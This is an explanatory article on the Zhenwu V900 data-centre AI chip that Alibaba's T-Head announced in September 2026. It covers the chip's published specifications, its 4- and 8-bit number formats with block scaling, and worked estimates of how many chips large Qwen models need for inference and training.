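# The Zhenwu V900: design and specifications of Alibaba's AI chip

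## What is the Zhenwu V900, and what did Alibaba announce?

The Zhenwu V900 (真武V900) is a data-centre chip for training and running large AI models. T-Head, the chip-design subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, unveiled it in Hangzhou on 22 September 2026 and plans to start mass production in the first quarter of 2027. It is the third Zhenwu chip T-Head made public in 2026. Almost every published figure about it comes from Alibaba or T-Head, and customers cannot yet buy the chip to check them.

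### What an AI accelerator does

The V900 is an AI accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Accelerators do many thousands of these calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor can do the same calculations but comparatively few at a time.

Many of the numbers in those tables are the model's parameters, the stored values that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the parameters by adjusting them slightly after each batch of examples. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Large models now have trillions of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, according to Chan (2026), *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*.

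FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, is the usual measure of an accelerator's peak speed. A FLOPS figure is meaningful only with a number format, because a chip processes more 4-bit numbers per second than 32-bit ones.

How fast a chip runs a model depends on its memory as well as its peak speed. Memory capacity, in gigabytes (GB), is how much data the chip's own memory holds. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), is how fast the chip can read that data. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations per second and read its memory at 4 TB/s, and it runs a model of 100 billion parameters at one byte each. To write one token (the word or piece of a word in which a language model reads and writes), it needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Those 200 billion operations take 0.2 milliseconds at peak speed. But the chip also has to fetch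 all 100 GB of parameters from memory, which takes 25 milliseconds, 125 times as long, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. Operators can reduce the idle time by answering many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter for the whole group every time it fetches it. Even then, FLOPS alone aren't enough to predict how fast a chip will run a model.

Arithmetic matters more in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text. Training the same 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The hypothetical chip would need about 190 years to do this. A thousand of them would need about ten weeks if they shared the work perfectly and always ran at peak speed. Real systems run well below peak, so developers need either more chips or more time.

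Using many accelerators together saves time and provides more memory. Once a model reaches a trillion parameters, a single machine runs short of memory and data bandwidth, as the IT168 reporter 钟 (2026) explains in *阿里云发布灵骏真武M890超节点，支持64卡互联与十万亿参数MoE推理*. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 GB, more than nineteen times the 144 GB on a Zhenwu M890, the V900's predecessor. Alibaba Cloud therefore rents out M890s in groups of 64, which pool 9,216 GB of memory. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max run on such groups, according to 钟 (2026) in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型*.

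When a model is split across chips, each chip works out its share of a result and often has to exchange it with the others before the next step can begin. Inter-chip bandwidth is the speed of that exchange over the direct links between accelerators. Manufacturers often give it in GB/s, so it can be confused with memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which data moves between a chip and its own memory. If the links between chips are slow, extra chips spend much of their time waiting. T-Head therefore sells the V900 as part of a larger system. The company joins accelerators into supernodes, groups linked so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine, and Alibaba Cloud joins supernodes into clusters over a data-centre network.

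### T-Head and the Zhenwu line

T-Head has existed since 2018, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack*. Besides accelerators, it designs the Yitian server processors, the ICN Switch chips that connect accelerators, the Panmai network cards and the Zhenyue controllers for solid-state drives. Together these cover most of the important chips in an AI server. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so it is a ready customer for all of them.

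Few details of the Zhenwu line were public before January 2026. On the 29th of that month, Chen (2026) reported in *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* that T-Head had released product information for the Zhenwu 810E, amid rumours that the company was preparing to list on the stock market. The 810E has 96 GB of HBM2e, a generation of high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips beside the processor in the same package), and an inter-chip bandwidth of 700 GB/s. Unnamed industry insiders told TechNode, a Chinese technology news site, that its performance was comparable to that of the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Alibaba Cloud was already using the 810E in clusters of 10,000 chips.

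The M890 followed on 20 May 2026, at an Alibaba Cloud event in Hangzhou. Alibaba (2026) lists 144 GB of memory and 800 GB/s of bandwidth between chips, and puts the chip's performance at three times that of the 810E. At the event, T-Head also introduced the first ICN Switch and T-Head SAIL, a software stack for running AI programs on Zhenwu chips. By then the company had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all kinds.

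The V900 came four months later. It has 216 GB of memory, exactly one and a half times as much as the previous chip, the same increase as between the first two chips.

### The launch on 22 September 2026

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, presented the V900 in the opening keynote of the 2026 Apsara Conference, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*. The conference is an annual cloud-computing and AI summit that Alibaba Cloud hosts in Hangzhou with the local government. In 2026 it ran until 24 September, and its central theme was AI agents.

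Eddie Wu presented the chip as part of a broader argument that what he called the age of machine intelligence rests on AI models, AI chips and AI cloud services. His central comparison in the chip section was that tokens are the electricity of the AI era and chips are the generators, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026). He sees almost no upper limit to the demand for tokens, so chips must keep improving in both performance and supply. In the same speech, he set out plans for Qwen models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters and a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032.

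Eddie Wu claimed that the V900 was the most powerful AI chip in China, that it delivered three times the performance of the M890, and that a single cluster could hold up to 500,000 of the chips. Reports of the first claim differ in scope. Chan quotes Wu as calling the V900 the "most powerful AI chip in China today". Taken literally, that comparison would include any Nvidia accelerator in use in a Chinese data centre. Yicai Global's translation calls it the country's most powerful "domestically developed" AI chip, which excludes foreign chips. T-Head's own claim is narrower still. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company ranked the V900 first among Chinese AI chips "in terms of computing performance", which leaves out memory and links.

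One Chinese account, *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026), is more modest than any of these. It calls the chip's computing performance 领先 ("leading"), which need not mean first, and its text appears to follow T-Head's own wording closely. Alibaba Cloud later made a stronger claim. On 19 November, the day of Alibaba's quarterly results, it described the V900 as 最强, the strongest Chinese-developed AI chip in computing performance, according to 凤凰网's *阿里云真武V900芯片明年一季度量产，AI超节点集群可扩至50万卡* (2026).

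Alibaba also displayed a new supernode server at the conference. It combines the V900 with the ICN Switch, a Panmai network card and a Zhenyue storage controller, according to *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*, a report from the launch by the journalist Jessie Wu (2026). *Alibaba builds its own AI stack*, by the analyst Peddie (2026), identifies the server as the next generation of Panjiu, the server family that already houses the M890. T-Head also presented its plans for Yitian processors. The first two are due in 2027, and a later one, the Yitian 750, will connect directly to Zhenwu accelerators over T-Head's own links.

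There has since been some confusion about the date. Jessie Wu covered the launch on the day it happened, 22 September, but EconoTimes' late-November article *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* cites an Alibaba announcement of 25 September.

### The published figures

T-Head has a basic specification sheet for the V900 on its website. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026) reports the sheet's contents and credits the numbers to Simon Sharwood of The Register, a British technology news site. In the table below, rows marked "product page" come from that article, rows marked "on stage" from Eddie Wu's keynote, and rows marked "press" from what T-Head told reporters.

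| Item | Published figure | Origin | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 216 GB | Product page | ChinaTechNews |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 1,200 GB/s | Product page | ChinaTechNews |
| Number formats | FP32 down to FP4 (32-bit to 4-bit numbers) | Product page | ChinaTechNews |
| Formats in which a block of numbers shares a scaling factor | MXFP8 and MXFP4, with additional scaling-factor formats and block sizes | Product page | ChinaTechNews |
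| Performance | Three times the M890 | On stage | Chan |
| Cluster size | Up to 500,000 chips | On stage | ChinaTechNews |
| Supernode size | More than 1,000 chips working as a single system | Press | Jessie Wu |
| Mass production and sale | First quarter of 2027 | Press | Zhang |

Only the first two rows give physical measurements of the chip itself. The performance figure is a ratio to an older product, and the cluster and supernode sizes depend at least as much on switches and networks as on the V900.

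Jessie Wu and Peddie both write that T-Head's links can join "thousands" of chips at full bandwidth. The Chinese phrase in 赵's report is 千卡, literally "a thousand cards", and the report also describes a thousand or more V900s working together like one "super chip". The table uses the lower supernode figure because it is safer.

The day after the launch Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, pointed out that even a theoretical FLOPS figure was missing. Alibaba and T-Head did not publish:

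- peak FLOPS, in any number format
- the type of memory
- memory bandwidth
- power consumption
- the manufacturing process
- the price

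## Which number formats does it compute in, and why do they matter?

T-Head has published no FLOPS figure, so the list of number formats is the most detailed public information about the V900's arithmetic. The chip supports all of them natively, meaning its circuits work directly on 32-, 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers. The shorter formats save memory and time but are less precise. According to 赵's launch report, the V900 can be used for everything from high-precision training to ultra-low-precision inference. Whether it can do both well depends on how much accuracy a model loses in the shorter formats and how the hardware limits that loss.

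### How a chip stores a number

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. A few more hold the exponent, which sets the power of two, and the rest (the mantissa) hold the digits after the leading 1. To store 0.40, a chip first turns it into 1.6 × 2⁻². The 8-bit format E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, which allow only eight steps of 0.125 between 1 and 2. The nearest value to 1.6 is 1.625, so the chip stores 1.625 × 2⁻², which is 0.40625.

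The table shows how the common formats represent 0.40. BF16 is a 16-bit alternative to FP16, and E5M2 is the other common kind of FP8.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value above zero | 0.40 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.400000006 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.3999 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.4004 |
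| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.40625 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.375 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A format with fewer mantissa bits rounds more coarsely. Within a format's ordinary range, rounding changes a number by at most about 0.05% in FP16, 6% in E4M3 and 20% in FP4. Having fewer exponent bits narrows the range, which can do more damage because numbers too small for the format become zero. This especially affects training, where many gradients (the values training software uses to adjust each parameter) are tiny. BF16 avoids most of this problem by keeping all eight of FP32's exponent bits and giving up mantissa bits instead.

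FP4 can represent only zero and, with either sign, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes it as a codebook with 15 marks.

Neural networks tolerate more rounding than most software. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, some too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. But the cancellation doesn't help if the format rounds most small numbers to zero.

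### Why fewer bits are faster

A trillion parameters take up 4,000 GB in FP32, 2,000 GB in FP16, 1,000 GB in FP8 and 500 GB in FP4, and the time needed to read them falls in proportion. At half a byte per parameter, the hypothetical chip in the previous section would fetch its model in 12.5 milliseconds instead of 25. That would nearly double how fast it generates text, even if its arithmetic were no faster.

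Shorter number formats usually make the arithmetic faster. A multiplier for short mantissas is much smaller than one for long mantissas, so more of them fit in the same area of silicon. The wiring that delivers the numbers shrinks only in proportion to their length, and designers commonly let the arithmetic units take in about the same number of bits per cycle in every format. Halving the length of each number then doubles the peak rate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have peak rates about twice that of BF16 for 8-bit numbers and four times for 4-bit numbers, according to Wallstreetcn's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* (2025). But their 6-bit formats run no faster than the 8-bit ones.

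Software can also waste the advantage of 4-bit numbers. One type of Blackwell instruction accepts a mix of 8-, 6- and 4-bit numbers, but it makes the 4-bit numbers take up twice as much of the chip's fast working memory as they need. Colfax Research therefore recommends the dedicated 4-bit instructions for work done entirely in FP4.

In practice the gain is well below the peak figure. The PyTorch project, which develops a widely used neural network framework, compared training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in BF16 and in MXFP8, an 8-bit format explained below. MXFP8 was 1.285 times as fast on 32 GPUs and 1.22 times as fast on 1,504. If the switch doubled the speed of one part of the job and left the rest unchanged, that part took up about 44% of the original running time on 32 GPUs and 36% on 1,504. Wallstreetcn says a whole training run becomes about twice as fast, which is hard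 to reconcile with these measurements.

Lu Shenghua, T-Head's senior director for its software ecosystem, compared peak performance figures to a character's combat rating in a video game, according to 网易's *平头哥不装了* (2026). Lu argued that customers notice how the whole application performs and what they pay for it.

### How block scaling rescues small numbers

Software has to scale data to fit the narrow ranges of FP8 and FP4. It divides a group of numbers by a common scale before rounding, stores the scale with them, and multiplies by it later. On Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, FP8 used one scale for an entire tensor (a table of numbers, such as one layer's parameters), so a single very large entry forced a large scale on all the others. According to Nvidia's developer blog, developers often had to use the less precise E5M2 format for gradients because of its wider range.

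Block scaling gives each small group of numbers its own scale. In September 2023, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm published a common standard for it, Microscaling or MX, through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. Lynskey, in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures*, counts six formats in the standard, all with blocks of 32 numbers. Nvidia's documentation defines a number in MXFP8 as

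x = x_fp8 × s_block

where x_fp8 is the stored 8-bit number and s_block is the scale that its block of 32 shares. The scale is itself an 8-bit number in a format called E8M0 (or UE8M0), which has only exponent bits and so can express nothing but powers of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. Spread over 32 numbers, those 8 bits add a quarter of a bit each. MXFP8 therefore costs 8.25 bits per number, and MXFP4 costs 4.25.

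Powers of two are cheap for hardware because multiplying by one changes only the exponent. The chip also doesn't have to rescale every number separately. When it multiplies two blocks, a and b, number by number and adds up the results, it can leave both scales until the end:

result = s_a × s_b × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₃₂b₃₂)

A shortened block of four numbers, 0.11, −0.02, 0.40 and 0.75, shows how MXFP4 works and where it fails. The largest value in FP4 is 6. Dividing the block's largest number, 0.75, by 6 gives 0.125, which happens to be a power of two and so can serve as the scale without rounding.

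| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest FP4 value | Multiplied by 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.125 |
| −0.02 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |

The largest number keeps its value, but the smallest becomes zero, because FP4 has nothing between 0 and 0.5 and anything below 0.25 after scaling rounds to zero. Even with a perfect scale, a number rounds to zero if it is less than one twenty-fourth the size of the largest in its block. In a full block, one outlier can turn the other 31 numbers into zeros.

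Smaller blocks reduce the rounding error. If the chip splits the four numbers into two pairs, 0.11 and −0.02 no longer share a scale with 0.75. The smallest power of two that keeps 0.11 within range is 0.03125. With that scale, the pair becomes 0.125 and −0.0156, so the smaller number isn't rounded to zero. A scale that isn't limited to powers of two brings both numbers closer to their true values. The ideal scale for this pair is 0.11 ÷ 6, or about 0.0183. E4M3 has mantissa bits, so it can represent values between powers of two. The nearest one to the ideal scale is about 0.0176, which makes the pair 0.105 and −0.0176.

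The restriction to powers of two causes problems when the largest number fits less neatly than 0.75 does. If it were 0.95, a scale of 0.125 would be too small, because the chip would have to reduce 0.95 to 0.75 (6 × 0.125), the largest value available at that scale. The next scale up, 0.25, rounds 0.95 to 1.0, but it leaves the top FP4 value unused and doubles the threshold below which numbers round to zero. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), a paper about another 4-bit format, lists this wasted range as one of MXFP4's weaknesses.

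According to Wallstreetcn, the MX standard recommends rounding the scale down, but Nvidia rounds it up because it found that rounding down made overflow and failed training runs more likely. Two chips that both support "MXFP8" can therefore behave differently in training.

Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, has both improvements in the example. It uses blocks of 16 values and E4M3 scales, which Nvidia says lower the overall rounding error.

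| | MXFP8 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Block scale | Power of two (E8M0) | Power of two (E8M0) | FP8 (E4M3) |
| Further scale for the whole tensor | No | No | Yes, in FP32 |
| Bits per number | 8.25 | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| A trillion parameters | 1,031 GB | 531 GB | 563 GB |

*HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* also rates NVFP4 as more accurate than MXFP4, without Nvidia's obvious conflict of interest in promoting its own format. The paper's objection is that NVFP4's E4M3 scale covers a much narrower range than a power-of-two scale, so software has to compute an additional scale for each tensor.

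### What T-Head changed in the V900

T-Head says it reworked the V900's Tensor Core, the unit that multiplies small tables of numbers in a single instruction, to make FP8 and FP4 calculations more precise. ChinaTechNews reports the claim but gives no measurement of the improvement.

T-Head's claim may refer to the way the chip adds up products. It can't refer to the stored numbers, because an FP4 number has 15 possible values on any chip. Suppose a chip keeps the running total with only ten mantissa bits. Once the total reaches 256, the next number it can represent is 256.25, so adding 0.1 leaves the total at 256, no matter how many times the chip does it. Keeping more bits of the total avoids this, which would be useful for both training and inference, but T-Head's wording could also mean something else.

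The additional scale formats and block sizes on T-Head's product page are easier to interpret. They go beyond standard MXFP8 and MXFP4, which fix the block at 32 numbers and the scale at a power of two. Colfax Research describes a similar choice on Blackwell, where software can use blocks of 16 or 32 and one 4-bit mode accepts either power-of-two or E4M3 scales. If the V900 accepts blocks of 16 with E4M3 scales, it supports the main parts of NVFP4, and software could supply the additional scale for each tensor. If T-Head has only added larger blocks, such as the 128-number blocks of an older Nvidia FP8 scheme, the chip gains compatibility with existing models but no accuracy in FP4.

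The published descriptions list FP32, FP8, FP4, MXFP8 and MXFP4, but not NVFP4. They don't give block sizes or scale formats, or specify which kinds of FP8 the chip accepts. In late November, EconoTimes' summary of Alibaba's announcements still mentioned only native FP8 and FP4. BF16 is also missing, but 钟 lists it for the M890, and T-Head is unlikely to have dropped it.

The kind of FP8 a chip uses matters when moving a model from other hardware. AMD's MI300 encodes FP8 differently from Nvidia's H100, according to Wallstreetcn, so a model may need conversion or recalibration to run reliably on a different chip, even if both support FP8.

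Without native support, a chip has to multiply each block by its scale and then do the arithmetic in a longer format, so it still saves memory but loses much of the gain in speed. Blackwell combines the two steps in a single instruction, as Triton's *Blocked-Scaled Matrix Multiplication* explains.

### Can one chip serve both training and inference?

Alibaba made the same argument for the M890 in May, saying that a chip that handles everything from FP32 to FP4 can do both accurate training and efficient inference. Training does need several formats at once. Wallstreetcn describes a typical MXFP8 recipe that uses 8-bit numbers for the large multiplications, BF16 or FP32 for more sensitive steps, and FP32 for adding up the products. The recipe also keeps a master copy of the parameters in FP32, because training changes them in very small steps. Adding 0.0001 to a parameter of 1.0 changes it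 in FP32 but not in BF16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.008.

The best evidence in Wallstreetcn's article for 8-bit training is a study in which Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, once in BF16 and once with MXFP8 rounding. Each version was trained on 15 trillion tokens with 3,072 Hopper GPUs. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, differed by less than 0.5%. They also scored about the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on nine reasoning tests.

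That is a very small loss over a long training run, but it does not show that the V900 would do as well. Hopper has no MX circuits, so Nvidia simulated the format by rounding numbers to MXFP8 and then multiplying them in BF16. The study tested the effect of rounding the inputs, but not how a real MXFP8 unit adds up its products, which can differ between chips. The model was also small compared with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has 300 times as many parameters.

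Eight-bit training also saves less memory than the bit counts suggest, so it is worthwhile mainly for its speed. Blocks must run in the direction in which the chip adds up the products, and that direction changes between the steps of training. Software therefore usually keeps two MXFP8 versions of each tensor, one for each direction, which together take 16.5 bits per number. That is slightly more than a single BF16 copy, and the FP32 master copy takes additional memory.

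Inference keeps no master copy of the weights and computes no gradients, so it can use shorter formats. Operators already run very large models this way. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Precision Comparisons* covers models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters in formats including FP4, FP8 and BF16. It compares only their speed and cost, and a model that runs faster in a shorter format may give worse answers.

The accuracy of 4-bit inference depends partly on what the operator converts. Storing only the parameters in FP4 saves memory, but the multiplications still run in a longer format. To get the full 4-bit speed, the operator must also convert the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. Activations often contain outliers, which blocks of 32 values with a power-of-two scale handle badly. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* describes NVFP4 as accurate enough for both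 parameters and activations, and credits it with first making 4-bit arithmetic practical. If that is right, the V900's unnamed block sizes and scale formats matter more for inference than its support for standard MXFP4.

Some developers also use 4-bit arithmetic in training. The reference page *block quants*, from the cloud-computing company Modal, names DeepSeek-V4 among the leading open models that used FP4 natively in training. T-Head proposes the shortest formats only for inference, so its claim doesn't depend on their use in training.

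The range of formats thus makes it plausible to use one chip for both jobs. Speed is the larger uncertainty. A chip can support FP32 and BF16 but run them too slowly for large-scale training to make economic sense, and outsiders can't tell whether the V900 is fast enough without FLOPS figures. Lu told 网易 that, as of late September, the company was still testing V900 samples internally while it prepared the software.

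## What can 216 GB of memory hold?

One V900 can hold a model of 108 billion parameters in FP16, about 209 billion in MXFP8 or about 406 billion in MXFP4, if nothing else takes up memory. Alibaba's largest models are many times bigger, so it is more useful to know how many chips one copy needs. T-Head hasn't published those counts, so the ones below are calculated from the 216 GB figure, taking a gigabyte as a billion bytes.

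### The parameters

The minimum number of chips is the size of the model's parameters divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 4,800 GB in FP16. Dividing by 216 GB gives 22.2, so the model needs at least 23 chips.

| Model | Format | Size of parameters | V900s | M890s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion parameters | FP16 | 4,800 GB | 23 | 34 |
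| | MXFP8 | 2,475 GB | 12 | 18 |
| | MXFP4 | 1,275 GB | 6 | 9 |
| 10 trillion parameters | FP16 | 20,000 GB | 93 | 139 |
| | MXFP8 | 10,313 GB | 48 | 72 |
| | MXFP4 | 5,313 GB | 25 | 37 |

Alibaba plans to give its next models 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. 理財周刊's *阿里自封「真武V900」中國最強AI晶片！一場提前兩季的量產豪賭* (2026) identifies these models as Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5. A 5-trillion-parameter model would need 24 V900s in MXFP8 or 13 in MXFP4.

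Alibaba Cloud says groups of 64 M890s, the older chip, can run models of up to 10 trillion parameters, as 钟 reported in August. Those 64 chips have 9,216 GB between them, which the table shows is too little for a model of that size in MXFP8, so the claim can only be true of a model in a 4-bit format. 64 V900s would have 13,824 GB, enough for the MXFP8 version with about 3,500 GB left over.

### The key-value cache

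Something has to be left over, because a running model also stores its context, the text it has read and written so far. For every token of context, each attention layer computes a key and a value, two short lists of numbers. To write the next token, the layer compares it with all the earlier keys and mixes the corresponding values according to how well they match. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the software keeps them in memory instead of working them out again for every new token. This store is the key-value cache, and its size per token is

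2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, and a head is one of several parallel sets of them in a layer.

According to the model card from Alibaba's Qwen team for the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, only 23 of the model's 92 layers use full attention, each with four key-value heads of 256 numbers. In a 16-bit format, the cache therefore takes 2 × 23 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 94,208 bytes per token, or 24.7 GB for the model's full standard context of 262,144 tokens. At a million tokens, the longest context Alibaba (2026) advertises for the model, the cache for a single user takes about 94 GB, or about 44% of the V900's memory.

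The other 69 layers use linear attention, which condenses the context into a state of fixed size. By the same kind of calculation, that state takes about 0.29 GB in 16-bit numbers, as much as the cache for 3,072 tokens. The cache for the 23 full-attention layers still grows with every token. If all 92 layers used full attention, it would grow four times as fast, and the standard context would take 99 GB. Nvidia says in a developer post that this design keeps memory bounded up to a million tokens, but that is true only of the linear layers.

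Six V900s have 1,296 GB of memory. The MXFP4 model takes up 1,275 GB and leaves 21 GB, which is less than one full-length conversation needs in 16 bits.

### Why real systems need more chips

The published files are also larger than the ideal sizes. vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide to running the model with the open-source inference program vLLM, lists an MXFP4 version of 1.45 TiB, or about 1,594 GB. That is a quarter more than the size calculated above, probably because the model's more sensitive parts were left in formats that use more bits. The file needs eight V900s instead of six.

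The guide then allows about 20% more memory than the size of each file, which raises the number of chips needed to nine. The usual way of splitting a model gives every chip a share of every layer, but it works only if the number of chips divides the model's 64 attention heads evenly, so the next option after eight chips is 16. Operators can instead give different layers to different groups of chips, but vLLM treats this as a fallback because it is slower.

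| Version | File size | V900s for the file alone | With vLLM's margin | Next permitted number | The same for M890s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2,496 GB | 12 | 14 | 16 | 32 |
| MXFP4 | 1,594 GB | 8 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

The V900 halves the number of chips needed in FP8. In MXFP4 the number stays the same, but the larger memory leaves room for more users.

The amount of room also depends on the layout. The model has only four key-value heads per layer, so if 16 chips share each layer, each head must be stored on four of them. Each chip then needs about 3.1 GB for a full-length conversation, even with the cache in an 8-bit format. The figure is the same with eight chips, since each still holds one whole head. This is consistent with vLLM's measurement that 70 GiB of cache was enough for 25 full-length requests, or 3.0 GB each, assuming the 70 GiB is one chip's share.

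| System running the MXFP4 file | Memory left per chip | Full-length conversations at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 V900s | 17 GB | 5 |
| 16 M890s | 44 GB | 14 |
| 16 V900s | 116 GB | 37 |

These are upper limits, because software also needs some working memory. An operator might buy more than the minimum because doubling the number of V900s makes room for seven times as many long conversations. Similarly, 50% more memory per chip can make room for over 50% more conversations. The parameters take up the same space on either chip, so all the additional memory is free for the cache, and 16 V900s have room for about 2.6 times as many conversations as 16 M890s.

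Most conversations are much shorter than 262,144 tokens. When vLLM's testers limited requests to 9,240 tokens, the same 70 GiB had room for 506 requests instead of 25. AI agents need more memory because they accumulate instructions, documents, code and logs as they work.

### What training adds

Conventional mixed-precision training with Adam needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, eight times as much as the FP16 model alone. It stores each parameter and its gradient in BF16 (2 bytes each) and keeps an FP32 master copy of the parameter (4 bytes). Adam, the most common optimizer (the algorithm that decides how far to move each parameter), adds two running averages in FP32, one of the gradient and one of its square, for another 8 bytes.

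| Model | Training data at 16 bytes per parameter | V900s | M890s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion parameters | 38,400 GB | 178 | 267 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 160,000 GB | 741 | 1,112 |

Memory use depends on the training recipe. Keeping the gradients in FP32 brings the total to 18 bytes per parameter, so the smaller model needs 200 V900s. Some newer optimizers keep only one running average and need less memory. Switching to MXFP8 doesn't save memory, since it usually needs two copies of the parameters.

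None of these counts includes activations. In inference, the chip can discard most of them at once. In training, it needs them again when it works backwards through the model to compute the gradients. Software can save space by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest, though this takes extra arithmetic. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 92 layers and passes 8,192 numbers per token from each layer to the next, even these inputs take 1.5 MB per token in BF16. One training text of 262,144 tokens would need 395 GB, almost the combined memory of two V900s.

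Training a 2.4-trillion-parameter model on 178 chips would take far too long, so developers use thousands. The memory on each chip determines how many chips must share one copy of the model. Larger memory lets fewer chips share each copy, and Jessie Wu notes that it can reduce the overhead of splitting a model and moving its data around. A supernode of 1,000 V900s would have 216,000 GB of memory, enough to hold the training state of a 10-trillion-parameter model with 56,000 GB left for activations.

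### Why capacity is only half of the matter

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text, because the chips have to read every parameter that a new token uses. Each token uses only a small part of Qwen3.8-Max, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 512 groups of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects 10 of them for each token. Including the parts that every token uses, 95 billion parameters are active per token. All 2.4 trillion still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different experts.

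If the chips share the reading evenly, the ceiling for one user is

tokens per second = (chips × bandwidth per chip) ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter + cache read per token)

If 16 V900s run the model in MXFP8 and each reads its memory at 4 TB/s, together they read 64 TB/s. The 4 TB/s is an assumption, not a T-Head figure. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) reports that Huawei planned the same bandwidth for a 144 GB memory of its own. The active parameters take up 98 GB, so one pass takes at least 1.5 milliseconds, which allows at most about 650 tokens per second with a short context. A full-length context in an 8-bit cache adds 3.1 GB of reading on every chip and lowers the maximum to about 430. Doubling the assumed bandwidth would double both limits.

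Actual speeds are lower. vLLM reports 133 tokens per second for one user, or 7.5 milliseconds per token, on eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs running a 4-bit version of the model. Nvidia rates each chip's memory bandwidth at 8 TB/s. At that speed, reading the active parameters should take less than 2 milliseconds, even if everything outside the experts is still in 16 bits. Most of the remaining time is probably spent exchanging results between chips and starting each small step of the calculation, so more bandwidth would help a single user only a little.

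Bandwidth matters more when the system is busy. The chips can normally read each parameter once for all the users they are serving, but in a mixture-of-experts model the users' tokens need different experts. If the router chooses experts evenly, 32 simultaneous tokens use about 47% of the experts in each layer. The chips then read about 12 times as many parameters as for one token, to produce 32 times as much text. Serving users together still reduces the reading per token, but by much less than in a model where every token uses the same parameters.

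At 128 simultaneous requests, the tokens use about 92% of the experts, so the eight Blackwell GPUs must read nearly the whole model in each pass. This should take about 20 milliseconds. vLLM measured 55 milliseconds per token in such a test, so reading accounts for more than a third of the time. Real routers spread tokens less evenly across the experts, which would lower the estimate somewhat.

Software can also get more than one token from each pass, so the formula limits passes per second rather than tokens per second. Qwen3.8-Max has a small extra part that predicts the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. With three tokens predicted at a time, vLLM's speed for one user rose from 133 to 304 tokens per second.

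Bandwidth matters more as memory grows. At 4 TB/s, a chip takes 36 milliseconds to read 144 GB and 54 milliseconds to read 216 GB. If the V900 reads no faster than the M890, filling the additional memory with parameters and conversations will slow its answers whenever the chip has to read most of it.

### What T-Head has not published

T-Head has not disclosed the memory type, bandwidth or number of memory stacks. 赵's launch report refers only to 大容量显存 ("large-capacity graphics memory"), and in late November EconoTimes still said only "GPU memory". 理財周刊, a Taiwanese investment magazine, listed memory bandwidth among the missing figures that make Alibaba's "most powerful" claim impossible to check, and noted that Huawei publishes its own.

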